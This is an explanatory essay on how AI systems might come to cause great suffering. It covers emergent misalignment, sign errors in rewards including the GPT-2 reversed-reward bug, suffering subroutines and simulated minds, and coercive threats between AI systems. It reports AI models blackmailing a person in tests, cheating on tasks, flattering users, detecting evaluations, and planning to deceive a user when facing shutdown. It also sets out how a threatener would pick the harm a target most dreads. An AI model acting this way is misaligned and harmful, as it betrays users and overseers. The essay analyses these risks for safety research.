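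The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, which ranged from helping people to defrauding the elderly. Activities that activated the "hostile" pattern usually ranked low, and artificially adding the pattern while the model read about an activity made that activity rank lower. In this test, the pattern made the model avoid activities rather than prefer cruel ones. But the researchers also report that emotion patterns affect how often the model blackmails people, cheats on tasks or flatters users, so calling a model "hostile" may sound figurative but can describe something that affects its behavior.

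*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that this is evidence of emotion concepts, but that complete artificial emotions would require more. It notes that the patterns for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those from third-person stories. The model seems to use many of the same mechanisms to write its own anger and a fictional character's.

AM sustains its hatred for 109 years. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state of that kind in the model's activity. The patterns of activity follow whichever emotion matters at a given point in the text, and can change with the next sentence. A model can still draw on earlier parts of the conversation, so anger expressed there may continue to influence it.

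### Neither malice nor indifference

A model that threatens one user and helps the next may not be pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) proposes incoherence as another way for advanced AI to fail. An incoherent system does harm because its behaviour is erratic, and its failures look more like industrial accidents than the results of a plan.

They divide a model's errors into two parts:

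error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error and variance is inconsistent error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One model always answers 10, and another answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance, because its answers average to 0. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

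The measure can be applied roughly to emergent misalignment. If a hostile answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and every question has a 20 per cent chance of getting a hostile answer, the average squared error is 0.2. The bias is also 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so the variance is 0.16 and incoherence is 80 per cent. By this measure, the fine-tuned GPT-4o is mostly erratic. Li and colleagues' results suggest that hostility may be concentrated in a few questions that nearly always provoke it, in which case the true figure is lower.

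Hägele and colleagues gave several models from 2025 science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time. In one family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, but that trend was noisy.

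The researchers conclude that future systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure supports this only in part, because it is a proportion. A model's share of random errors can be higher because it makes fewer errors overall, even if some consistent errors remain. Those may matter more, because random actions rarely add up to a takeover, while even a weak consistent preference can guide thousands of decisions in the same direction. Giving a wrong answer in an exam is also quite different from pursuing a wrong goal.

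### Does it matter if the malice is only an act?

The models in the emergent misalignment experiments lost nothing by being hostile, so the experiments don't show whether they would give up another goal to harm people. A better test would score a fine-tuned model on an unrelated task and deduct points whenever it harmed a user. If the model kept causing harm across different subjects and formats even as the penalty rose, that would be much stronger evidence of malice than praise for the fictional computer AM.

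A lasting motive should also survive attempts to remove it, or at least lead a capable model to resist them. The insecure-code model lost nearly all of its misalignment after training on 120 ordinary examples. It also openly said it wanted to enslave humanity. A clever agent that really wanted this would have good reason to hide it, while a villain in a story can announce it. However, in Evans's early experiments with reasoning models, one model that was about to be shut down planned in its written reasoning to deceive the user with a command that might not work.

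A model that is only playing a malicious character can do as much harm as one that is actually malicious. If it writes code with a hidden flaw, an attacker can exploit that flaw regardless of what character the model was playing. Even if the models that blackmailed Kyle were only acting out a dramatic story, a model with access to a real inbox would have sent a real threat. Developers also run many copies of a model at once, so a character that appears in only a small share of conversations could still harm a lot of people.

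Whether a system is playing a villain or has a lasting malicious motive matters more for its later behavior. A role may disappear when the conversation ends, and developers may be able to train it away easily once they notice it. A long campaign against humanity would require the same aim to persist for months, through many tasks and attempts at correction. A system that works from its own notes might manage this without any lasting hatred, if each hostile entry made it more likely to continue in the role. Training could also turn the role into a stable motive by repeatedly rewarding it, such as in contests where spite gives a bargaining advantage.

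Yudkowsky's argument from evolution gives little reassurance here, because a language model can learn vengefulness from people's descriptions without evolving it. Betley and colleagues unintentionally produced something like it. So far, the result looks more like a role that a model sometimes plays than a fixed negative w. A machine like AM therefore seems unlikely to come from present training methods alone, but developers can't rule out hostile behaviour just because they never programmed hatred.

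## How could a sign error turn good values into cruelty?

Training on human writing seems unlikely to produce a machine like AM by itself. In theory, a coding error could do so much more directly. Suppose developers succeed in building a system that cares about people (w = 1), but a misplaced minus sign then changes w to −1. The system is now malicious, whether or not it feels any hatred.

Researchers call this a near miss: an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds and is therefore worse than a complete failure. (In accident investigation, the term means an incident that could easily have caused harm but didn't.) Maximizing paperclips doesn't involve looking for whatever hurts people most, but a system that promotes human welfare needs an accurate measure of how well people are faring, and the same measure identifies the conditions in which they fare worst.

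### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, described a near miss he called SignFlip. An AI contains a perfect representation, V, of everything humanity values, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray, a particle from space that can change a bit in a computer's memory, reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people regard as worst. Tomasik offered this as a toy example and hoped that it was unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, so he worried slightly more about human mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign, as he used to do in college physics problems.

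His real-life example is the hacking of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Podesta received an email, supposedly from Google, warning that hackers had tried to get into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. Charles Delavan, who worked for the campaign, replied that the email was legitimate and recommended a new password. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply led the aide to click on the fraudulent email, which gave the attackers access, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

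How bad a reversal is depends on what the system valued beforehand.

| What the system values | Working as intended | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering | As much happiness as possible | As much suffering as possible |
| Only the absence of suffering | No suffering | As much suffering as possible |
| Only happiness | As much happiness as possible | No happiness, perhaps an empty universe |
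| Paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | No paperclips |

Tomasik joked that SignFlip may be the only good argument for caring about happiness alone. He also pointed out that if people came to care about insects and passed that concern on to the AI, a reversed AI would torment insects too.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of abnormal minds that suffer from something like depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Gloor (2016) described much the same failure in *Suffering-focused AI safety* under the name "miserable creatures".

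SignFlip would produce far more suffering per unit of hardware than MisconfiguredMinds. Suppose a given amount of hardware can run a mind that suffers at any level from 0 to 1,000. The SignFlip machine searches for the design that reaches 1,000. The MisconfiguredMinds machine searches for whatever scores best on its faulty test of happiness, and the minds that pass might suffer at level 5 or 50. The MisconfiguredMinds machine isn't malicious, because it gains nothing from their misery and would switch to contented minds if those scored higher on its test.

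A system that cared only about preventing suffering would never cause MisconfiguredMinds, since it would have no reason to create minds. But a sign error in this system would be among the worst, because it would make the system seek to cause suffering. Values that protect against one of these failures can therefore leave people exposed to the other.

### Could alignment research make things worse?

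If near misses are worse than complete failures, partial progress in alignment could be dangerous. Tomasik drew near-miss risk as a hump-shaped curve. With no alignment research, developers build something like a paperclip maximizer, and the risk of a near miss is roughly zero because nobody aimed at human values. With perfect research, the risk is zero again. In between, more research raises the risk until it peaks, then lowers it.

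Nobody knows how close to a friendly AI the danger peaks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wondered how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones. He expected to find out only by trying to build such systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

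A simple formula shows how the risk of SignFlip could rise and then fall as research progresses. Let a be the chance that a system represents human values accurately, and f the chance that a fault then reverses them and nobody notices in time. The risk is a × f. If research raises a and lowers f so that f = 1 − a, the risk is 0.09 when a is 0.1, 0.25 when a is 0.5, and 0.09 when a is 0.9.

But a and f can change independently. Developers can lower f with ordinary checks on their code long before anyone knows how to raise a. If f never exceeds one in 10,000, neither does the risk, whatever stage the research has reached. Tomasik similarly advised people who worry about near misses to work on preventing them specifically, rather than just trying to increase or reduce the total amount of alignment research.

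His curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. He wasn't sure that near-miss systems would cause more total suffering than paperclip maximizers. A MisconfiguredMinds system might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid running simulations that contained them.

### One chance in a million

Tomasik also used SignFlip to ask whether people who want less suffering should want AI to share their view. Call the greatest amount of suffering that an advanced civilisation could create S. He supposed that by default the future will contain about a millionth of that. If AI comes to oppose suffering, the best it can do is remove this millionth. If a fault reverses the AI, the result is S. With a probability p of reversal, the expected amount of suffering is

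p × S + (1 − p) × 0 = pS

This is more than a millionth of S whenever p is more than one in a million. If p were one in 100,000, giving the AI a concern for suffering would lead to ten times as much expected suffering as leaving it out.

If a sign error makes an AI maximize suffering instead of minimizing it, the harm depends on the fact that far more suffering could exist than otherwise would. Someone who wants more paperclips would lose little from the same error, because the default future contains hardly any paperclips.

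The result depends heavily on several assumptions. The millionth is a made-up figure, and if the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that a reversed AI succeeds completely. If it caused only a thousandth of S, the threshold would again rise to about one in a thousand. Finally, the calculation counts only suffering, so it gives no weight to the happiness that a well-aligned AI might create.

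The calculation also treats the whole risk of reversal as a result of the concern for suffering. But ordinary human values already include a strong dislike of agony, so if developers were going to give the AI those values anyway, a reversal would be about as bad whether or not anybody had campaigned against suffering. Tomasik called the calculation simplistic and had no settled opinion on the question. He suspected that concern for suffering does much more good than harm among people who can research such problems, but he was less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

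### Keeping away from the worst designs

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed a design rule for the same worry. He defined a hyperexistential risk as an AI that would produce an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His rule is that an advanced AI's design should be far enough from the design of any such AI that no small error can turn one into the other. An AI that contains an exact V breaks the rule even if it works perfectly, because a single flipped sign would make it maximise −V. An explicit V would also show an extortionist which threat would be most effective.

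Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to V. Developers could make the AI treat the appearance of a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper as the worst possible outcome. If a cosmic ray reversed the AI's goal, it would then fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. He thought this would fail, because the AI would notice that nobody has any reason to produce the papers except that the decoy is in its goal. It could best prevent them by deleting the decoy from the next version of itself. A better decoy would be some harmless event that is bound to happen occasionally, since deleting the decoy would not prevent it. Developers would have to give this event a small weight, or the AI would neglect V to prevent it.

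He preferred to leave the dangerous information out. An early advanced AI would carry out limited tasks for its operators and avoid all side effects except those they had approved. It would contain no description of fates worse than death, and people who labelled examples for it would give death and anything worse the same label. Reversing such a system's goal might still kill everyone, but the reversed goal would not single out anything worse than death.

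Yudkowsky thought designers could keep an AI further from outcomes like the one in Ellison's story than from extinction. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small error away from one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34. Engineers accept that similarity and try to prevent the error. Far fewer goals would lead to outcomes like Ellison's, since most simple goals would merely kill people, so it should be easier to stay well away from them. He thought these outcomes were bad enough that even a tiny probability was worth reducing.

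Following the rule would have drawbacks, as two readers pointed out in comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the article. One noted that if such an AI had to choose between death and something worse, it wouldn't care which happened, and that it would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die. The other doubted that anyone can teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they dread, since finding out whether somebody values freedom from pain requires comparing it with being in pain.

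The rule also implies that developers shouldn't try to make an early advanced AI learn human values in full. But language models have already learned about nearly everything people fear. Knowing what torture is doesn't give a model a goal that refers to it, but a model with faulty goals could draw on a lot of dangerous knowledge.

Gloor suggested giving an AI a simpler and less ambitious backup goal, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. This precaution wouldn't require the AI to remain ignorant, but developers would still have to choose good checks and make sure the backup took over when it should.

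### The reward that OpenAI reversed by accident

OpenAI once accidentally trained a language model on a reward with the wrong sign, during early work on using human judgements to train such models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the accident. One of the researchers' aims was to make GPT-2 continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations with high scores.

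Training on such a score alone tends to produce nonsense that happens to score well. In one test of this kind, the model wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty and trained the model on

R = r − βK

where K measures how much likelier the trained model is to write a given text than the original GPT-2, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary English.

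A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the reward. Reversing all of R gives −r + βK, which rewards text that the original model would hardly ever write, so the result should have been gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Most likely, the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left −r − βK. Training then pushed the model toward text that the reward model scored lowest, while keeping its English fluent.

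The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The reversed model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests borrowing an idea from Toyota, whose factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller stop the training.

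The accident illustrates Yudkowsky's point about describing the worst case. Without the rule against explicit text, the reversed model would probably have written gloomy stories, but the rule meant that the reversed training rewarded something worse. OpenAI called the output "maximally bad", but it was the worst only by the standards of a reward model trained on short passages of fiction. GPT-2 had not learned in detail what people dread most and could not have brought it about.

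### Later reversals

People have also reversed models on purpose. A company that makes machine-learning software for drug discovery tested how well its system could find poisons. Within six hours, the system had generated one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many candidates that it predicted would be deadlier. A model that recognises toxic molecules so that chemists can avoid them can be just as useful to someone looking for them.

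In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately reversed the training labels for two reward models that anyone can download. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, always marking the harmful answer as better. Neither model had preferred harmful advice before this training, but afterwards the Llama-based model preferred it in roughly 86 to 97 per cent of test pairs from seven other subjects, including law, home safety and relationships. In a control experiment, both medical answers in each training pair were sound and the politer one was marked as better. After that training, the model still preferred the safe answer in about 90 per cent of test pairs.

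The reversal spread between subjects much as emergent misalignment does in language models, but in the part of the system that supplies the reward. It barely showed on a standard benchmark, where the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8 to about 79, still higher than the other model's score before any harmful training. However, the Llama model had learned to favour bad advice, which is much less than a full reversal of human values. On broad questions, such as what to do when bored, it preferred the harmful answer in only 17 per cent of pairs after the medical training and 37 per cent after the financial training.

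Random label errors have a different effect from a sign error. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. Wu also trained reward models on data after randomly swapping some of the labels. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With 50 per cent swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of many answers was no better than picking at random, although the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of options grew.

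When half the labels are wrong, they contain no information about what people prefer, so errors of this kind push a system towards indifference. A reversal requires errors that mostly point the same way. A bug in the code can easily produce these, but careless labellers probably can't. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, so it had scrambled the preferences more than reversed them. Nobody noticed it for months after the data's release, until somebody inspected the examples by hand.

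Models trained on faulty rewards can also reach the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to lecture slides by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, OpenAI's explanation was that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main ones. The benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test that tracked flattery. The episode shows that a well-resourced developer can overlook a faulty reward, although the fault here was not a sign error.

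### How likely is a catastrophic reversal?

The GPT-2 bug led to a long online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One sceptic there argued that a sign error would produce cruelty only if nearly everything else about the AI were perfect. The AI would need a correct description of human welfare and the ability to act on it, or else "it would just use us for fuel and building material". Its developers would also have to miss a mistake that people already know to look for.

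The requirement for near-perfect values seems right, and Carlsmith's argument from Goodhart's law supports it. If a system's values match human ones only for ordinary outcomes, the outcome it ranks lowest may be as strange and irrelevant to people as the one it ranks highest. An AI with reversed values and a crude idea of misery might fill space with pictures of sad faces. People who think alignment is very hard should therefore worry less about SignFlip than people who expect alignment to succeed.

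Another objection is that current systems contain no explicit V. A language model's preferences depend on billions of numbers together, so a cosmic ray that changed one of them would be very unlikely to turn kindness into cruelty. This makes the literal version of SignFlip implausible for these systems. A sign error is more plausible during training, because the reward is a single number and one line of code can reverse it. But the reward reflects what raters approve of in the answers they see, so reversing it would produce a model that insults people or gives them dangerous advice. Such a model could do real damage, though nowhere near enough to create the worst possible world.

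Testing would catch a complete reversal as soon as somebody looked, as happened in 2019. One participant in the discussion thought an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective had less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone before anybody noticed. In this person's experience, an AI with a reversed objective usually fails to learn anything. The participant thought the bug would be more dangerous if developers inserted the goal into a system that already knew a great deal about the world, but seriously doubted that they would build AI that way.

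Language models partly fit the participant's dangerous case. They learn about the world from text before any reward training begins, which is why GPT-2 could still write fluently when its reward was reversed. But they don't take a goal literally from a line of code, as that case requires. Someone else asked whether a reversed AI could pretend to be friendly until its release, and was told that it would take time to learn to deceive. That answer is less reassuring for a model that has already learned what deception is from text, and some current models can detect when they are being tested.

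Tests also offer less protection against a reversal that affects only some subjects or happens after testing ends. Puri and Prakash's model might have passed a check of its overall benchmark score but would have failed on a few dozen pairs of safe and harmful answers, which are easy to produce if somebody thinks of it. For faults that occur later, Tomasik suggested error-correcting memory and having independent teams specify the goal separately.

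We can't use these estimates to decide whether the risk exceeds Tomasik's threshold. The one-in-a-million figure was for everyone's death, not for the greatest possible suffering, and the participant said they would have gone lower if they didn't generally distrust very small probabilities. Another participant lowered an initial estimate of around one in 3,000 by a factor of ten after hearing the arguments. Tomasik's default of a millionth was also only an illustration. His calculation shows that a very small chance of reversal could matter, which is enough reason to spend a few extra hours checking signs.

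The objections are weaker against MisconfiguredMinds, which could result from a slightly mistaken idea of happiness, without a reversed sign or a near-perfect grasp of human values. Tests might miss the mistake, because minds the AI designed to count as happy might also report being happy. But MisconfiguredMinds requires an AI that sets out to fill the universe with minds, and no developer has to give an AI such an ambitious goal.

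## Could an indifferent system create suffering as a by-product?

Unlike the AI in MisconfiguredMinds, a paperclip machine has no reason to fill the universe with minds, but it might build minds as tools. If those minds could suffer, a machine with w = 0 would not aim to hurt them, but it would have no reason to avoid hurting them. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that this lack of restraint is enough for a disaster. People evolved empathy partly because they had to deal with one another, whereas a superintelligence that rules alone may have no use for it. It would have an incentive to create whatever furthers its goals, with nothing to discourage it from causing suffering in the process.

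H has so far measured human welfare, but here it has to cover anything that can suffer, including computer programs if they can. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine can do a job using either workers that feel pain and 100 units of electricity, or workers that feel no pain and 101 units. At w = 0 it uses the workers that feel pain, because that saves one unit. If somebody then finds a design that feels no pain and needs only 99 units, the machine switches at once. An indifferent machine therefore causes suffering only when the method that uses the fewest resources involves it, while a malicious one would use extra resources to cause it.

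### Minds simulated to make predictions

Bostrom called the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". In *Superintelligence* (2014), as Sotala and Gloor describe it, he discussed an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology and sociology, and then destroys them. According to a short LessWrong entry on mind crime, the AI need not affect anything outside its own computer. Locking a dangerous AI in a sealed machine could therefore protect everyone outside without preventing a catastrophe for the simulated minds.

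While people could still switch it off, the paperclip machine could use such simulations to predict how its programmers would react to what it told them. That use would end once people were gone, but the machine might still try to work out whether it would meet other civilisations in space. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI could simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate where the "Great Filter" lies, meaning whatever stops most planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The simulation might repeat the suffering of wild animals over Earth's history. DiGiovanni adds that whoever ran it might leave the suffering in to keep the simulation accurate or to save effort.

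A simulator can't always leave suffering out, because suffering may be part of what it is meant to predict. A model that predicts what a terrified programmer will do has to contain something that functions as terror, though it may not feel like anything.

### Workers driven by pain

Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011. A subroutine is a part of a program that performs one task. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, he extends the word to the components of any larger system, especially those too simple to speak up for themselves. Unlike a simulation, which deliberately models a living thing, a subroutine exists to do a job, and any suffering would be incidental.

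A superintelligence with a large project would probably want many helpers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* predicts that it would build factories, control centres and "helper robots", and says the helpers would more plausibly be purpose-built AIs than enslaved people. A few such digital minds could soon become an enormous population because, as Shulman and Bostrom note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly.

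Sotala and Gloor argue that the helpers might feel pain because pain guides behaviour in animals, and the fact that it evolved suggests it may be the simplest way to do this. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and other resources. An AI that supplied its helpers with everything they needed might need only the specific responses from them. The helpers would then feel fear and disgust but hardly any joy.

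In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik imagines an AI that studies string theory by setting up competing research teams of programs and giving more computing power to the successful ones. It could reward a discovery with a little pleasure, or with brief relief from constant discomfort. If both designs worked equally well, a machine with w = 0 would have no reason to prefer either, while one with even the slightest concern for the workers would choose pleasure. Shulman commented that there can be "smiling happy subroutines too", and he was right that indifference alone doesn't favour misery over happiness. Sotala and Gloor need Fredrickson's theory, or something like it, to predict mostly misery.

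### Four conditions and a multiplication

Both routes depend on the same four conditions. The numbers in this table are invented, and each probability applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| | Simulated people | Worker programs |
|---|---|---|
| Such a process can be conscious | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| It would suffer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The suffering, or whatever causes it, is useful to the machine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
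| No cheaper method does the same work | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Chance that all four hold | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Number the machine would run | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Expected number that suffer | 10 million | 3 billion |

With these figures, there is a 99 per cent chance that no simulated person suffers and a 1 per cent chance that a billion do, which gives the expected 10 million. If any condition is certain to fail, the expected number is zero, however much computing power the machine has. Otherwise, making one condition ten times less likely reduces the expected number by as much as giving the machine a tenth of the computing power.

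Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Even someone who put the chance of all four conditions being met at one in a trillion would expect ten trillion suffering minds. Because this calculation gives an alarming answer for almost any probability, it is a poor guide to how worried people should be. It is more useful for identifying which condition people disagree about.

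The multiplication also treats the number of workers and the lack of a more efficient method as unrelated. A machine that runs a trillion workers has far more to gain from a slightly more efficient design than one that runs a hundred, so it will search harder for one. The table also counts every sufferer equally. Tomasik would give a very simple program much less weight, because he multiplies how bad it would be to frustrate the program's goals by how plausible it is that the program has any.

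### Would a clever machine need to do this?

People predict one another every day without creating a second person in their heads, and an advanced AI should be able to use better methods than brute-force simulation. One concession in a longer article on mindcrime, also on LessWrong, is that an efficient model might work with probabilities over many possible people and never consider one exact person. For example, an AI doesn't need to model anyone's inner life to forecast umbrella sales.

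The article replies that a model doesn't have to be an exact copy of anyone to be conscious. It may treat some parts of a mind abstractly and still compute the rest in enough detail to make a person. The machine may also model many possible versions of each person it deals with. Even following the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

This reply shows that efficient prediction could create conscious minds, but gives little reason to think that it would. An indifferent machine saves computing power wherever it can, so it will leave out anything unnecessary for its predictions. Suffering would remain only if it were necessary for a prediction, or an inevitable result of something that was.

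Learning may not need pain either. Tomasik notes that in reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward may leave the program's behaviour unchanged. In a task of fixed length, for instance, a program that gets +5 for success and −8 for failure should learn the same behaviour from +15 and +2. So if the program has experiences, the minus sign can't be what makes them painful, and a developer couldn't remove the pain by adding ten to every reward.

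The LessWrong article also raises the possibility that the most efficient subsystems would be conscious but unable to feel pleasure or pain. A machine might then create and delete great numbers of them without any of them suffering. A character in Tomasik's dialogue suggests that a machine might not need separate agents at all, because it could solve its problems mathematically instead of letting programs compete through trial and error. Tomasik answers that building solar colonies would still take supervisors and workers. That seems likely, but they wouldn't have to be in pain. Tomasik expects designers to make robots that want to do their tasks and perhaps feel some mild unpleasantness when they waste energy.

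Sotala and Gloor's argument from evolution is weaker than it looks because evolution could only modify the animals it already had, while an engineer can start afresh. Pain in animals shows that pain works, but it doesn't show that pain is the most efficient option. Bostrom warned that among digital copies of human brains, anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. Such copies would inherit human emotions, so his warning applies less clearly to workers designed from scratch.

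DiGiovanni leaves open how hard it is to design minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, he thinks this kind of disaster is unlikely by default. If it takes effort, some agents won't have enough incentive to do it, and an indifferent machine (w = 0) would have no incentive at all.

### If programs can suffer at all

Whether a program can be conscious is disputed, and the answer could differ between the two routes. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom assumed that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, such as neuron by neuron, and he called this assumption widely accepted. The assumption covers the most detailed simulations of people, but not a program that schedules wire deliveries.

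Tomasik thinks all systems are at least marginally conscious, and rejects the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's stricter view that a being can suffer only if, among other things, it experiences the suffering as its own. Tomasik's view makes suffering subroutines far more common, but a machine's motives less important. He suggests that a utopia of blissful simulated people might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because human minds are complicated and have fairly intelligent parts. Anyone who agrees should worry about the total amount of computation, and much less about the value of w. The argument that indifference is especially dangerous works best if some programs can suffer and others can't, so that a machine could choose between them.

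A machine that cared about suffering would also have to know which programs suffer to avoid causing it. Yudkowsky proposed a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", which the LessWrong article calls a nonperson predicate. The machine could then run only the programs labelled "definitely not a person". Such a test seems very hard to write, and handing the problem to an AI may be dangerous. To work out what people would conclude about consciousness after long reflection, the AI might simulate people reflecting on it, and those simulated people could suffer. A caring machine could therefore cause the same kind of suffering as an indifferent one because it didn't know which programs suffer.

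### How far the comparison with factory farming goes

A machine could also care about people and still let its workers suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence whose makers taught it to value only human beings, so it gives no weight to any other mind. They also describe one that counts everyone's happiness and suffering but is in a great hurry. On an estimate they cite, each second of delay in settling space loses 100 trillion potential lives. At that rate, spending a day designing robots that can't feel pain would lose about nine billion billion lives, so the machine might build robots that feel pain instead.

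Factory farming is a familiar case of care that does not extend beyond one's own species. Sotala and Gloor count it among the ways technology has created new suffering, and cite Ben West's view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than farmed meat, the same desire for efficiency that led people to build factory farms could lead them to close them, much as machines have reduced the demand for forced labour. Similarly, the machine with the electricity bill would switch to workers that feel no pain if they were cheaper to run.

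But farmers start with animals that already feel pain. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of it. An AI would design its own workers and could leave pain out. A chicken's misery also results from crowding and fast growth, and doesn't itself help to produce the meat. An AI that trained its workers with pain would be using the pain itself. Slavery is a closer precedent for this use of pain. DiGiovanni attributes most of the suffering slavery caused to a lack of moral consideration for the victims, but he makes an exception for corporal punishment, which slaveholders inflicted on purpose. When they did this to extract work, they used pain as a tool, as the AI would.

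People care a little about farm animals, so their w for animals is small but above zero. Some pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors, or vote for laws against the smallest cages, even though this raises food prices. Reform can therefore begin before a cheaper method exists. A superintelligence with w = 0 that ruled alone would have no customers or voters to satisfy, and it would stop hurting its workers only when that saved it resources.

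## Why would threats between AI systems aim at what the victim most disvalues?

An indifferent superintelligence that ruled alone would have no reason to cause suffering beyond what its own work involved. If several powerful systems existed at once, one might cause suffering in order to influence another. It would do this by making a coercive threat, which means trying to get a target to comply by committing to harm its interests if it doesn't. When language models blackmailed Kyle in Anthropic's tests, his humiliation was useful to them only because he wanted to avoid it. A threat between AI systems would likewise exploit whatever the target wants to avoid.

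Suppose one system, the threatener, demands a resource that is worth x to another system, the target. The target believes that if it refuses, the threatener will carry out the threat with probability p. It disvalues the threatened harm by d. Refusing therefore has an expected loss of p·d, and the target gives up the resource if

p·d > x

Suppose the target would lose 10 units of value by giving in, and there is a 10% chance that the threatener carries out its threat if the target refuses. If the threatener says it will wreck some of the target's machines, a loss of 15, the expected loss from refusing is 1.5, so the target refuses. With the same effort, the threatener could instead threaten to torment beings that the target protects, which the target counts as a loss of 200. The expected loss from refusing is then 20, so the target complies.

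With these values of x and p, a threat works only if d is above 100. A threat that would take a lot of resources to carry out is harder to believe, which lowers p, and it wastes more if the target refuses. The threatener therefore looks for the largest d it can get for each unit of resources. A very large d also makes up for a low p. If d were 2,000, the target would comply even if it thought there was only a 0.6 per cent chance that the threatener meant it.

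The threatener's feelings about the protected beings don't affect this calculation. It can be indifferent to them (w = 0) and still choose to torment them because the target cares about them. An agent that cares about suffering therefore makes suffering useful to an opponent who doesn't. An opponent could not extort anything from a paperclip maximizer by threatening to torture people. It would have to threaten the paperclips, and destroying paperclips causes no suffering.

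This is awkward for AI alignment because the vulnerable system is the one that works as its developers intended. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) notes that failures of cooperation between powerful agents that represent human values may be especially harmful when they involve threats.

### Why would anyone carry out a threat?

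If a threat works, the only harm is that the target loses the resource. The suffering happens only if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which by then gains it nothing. Clifton illustrates this problem with a small game, in which the target's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Threatener makes a threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
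| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the threatener and the target move in turn, and the threatener can still back down after a refusal, it should back down. Carrying out the threat would lower its payoff by 2 and could not change the target's answer. A target that foresees this will refuse, and a threatener that foresees the refusal won't make the threat.

The threatener can escape this reasoning by committing itself, for example by handing the decision to a program that it can't switch off. A target that sees the program loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so it gives in. A threatener that expects to make many threats can also carry out one of them so that later targets believe it.

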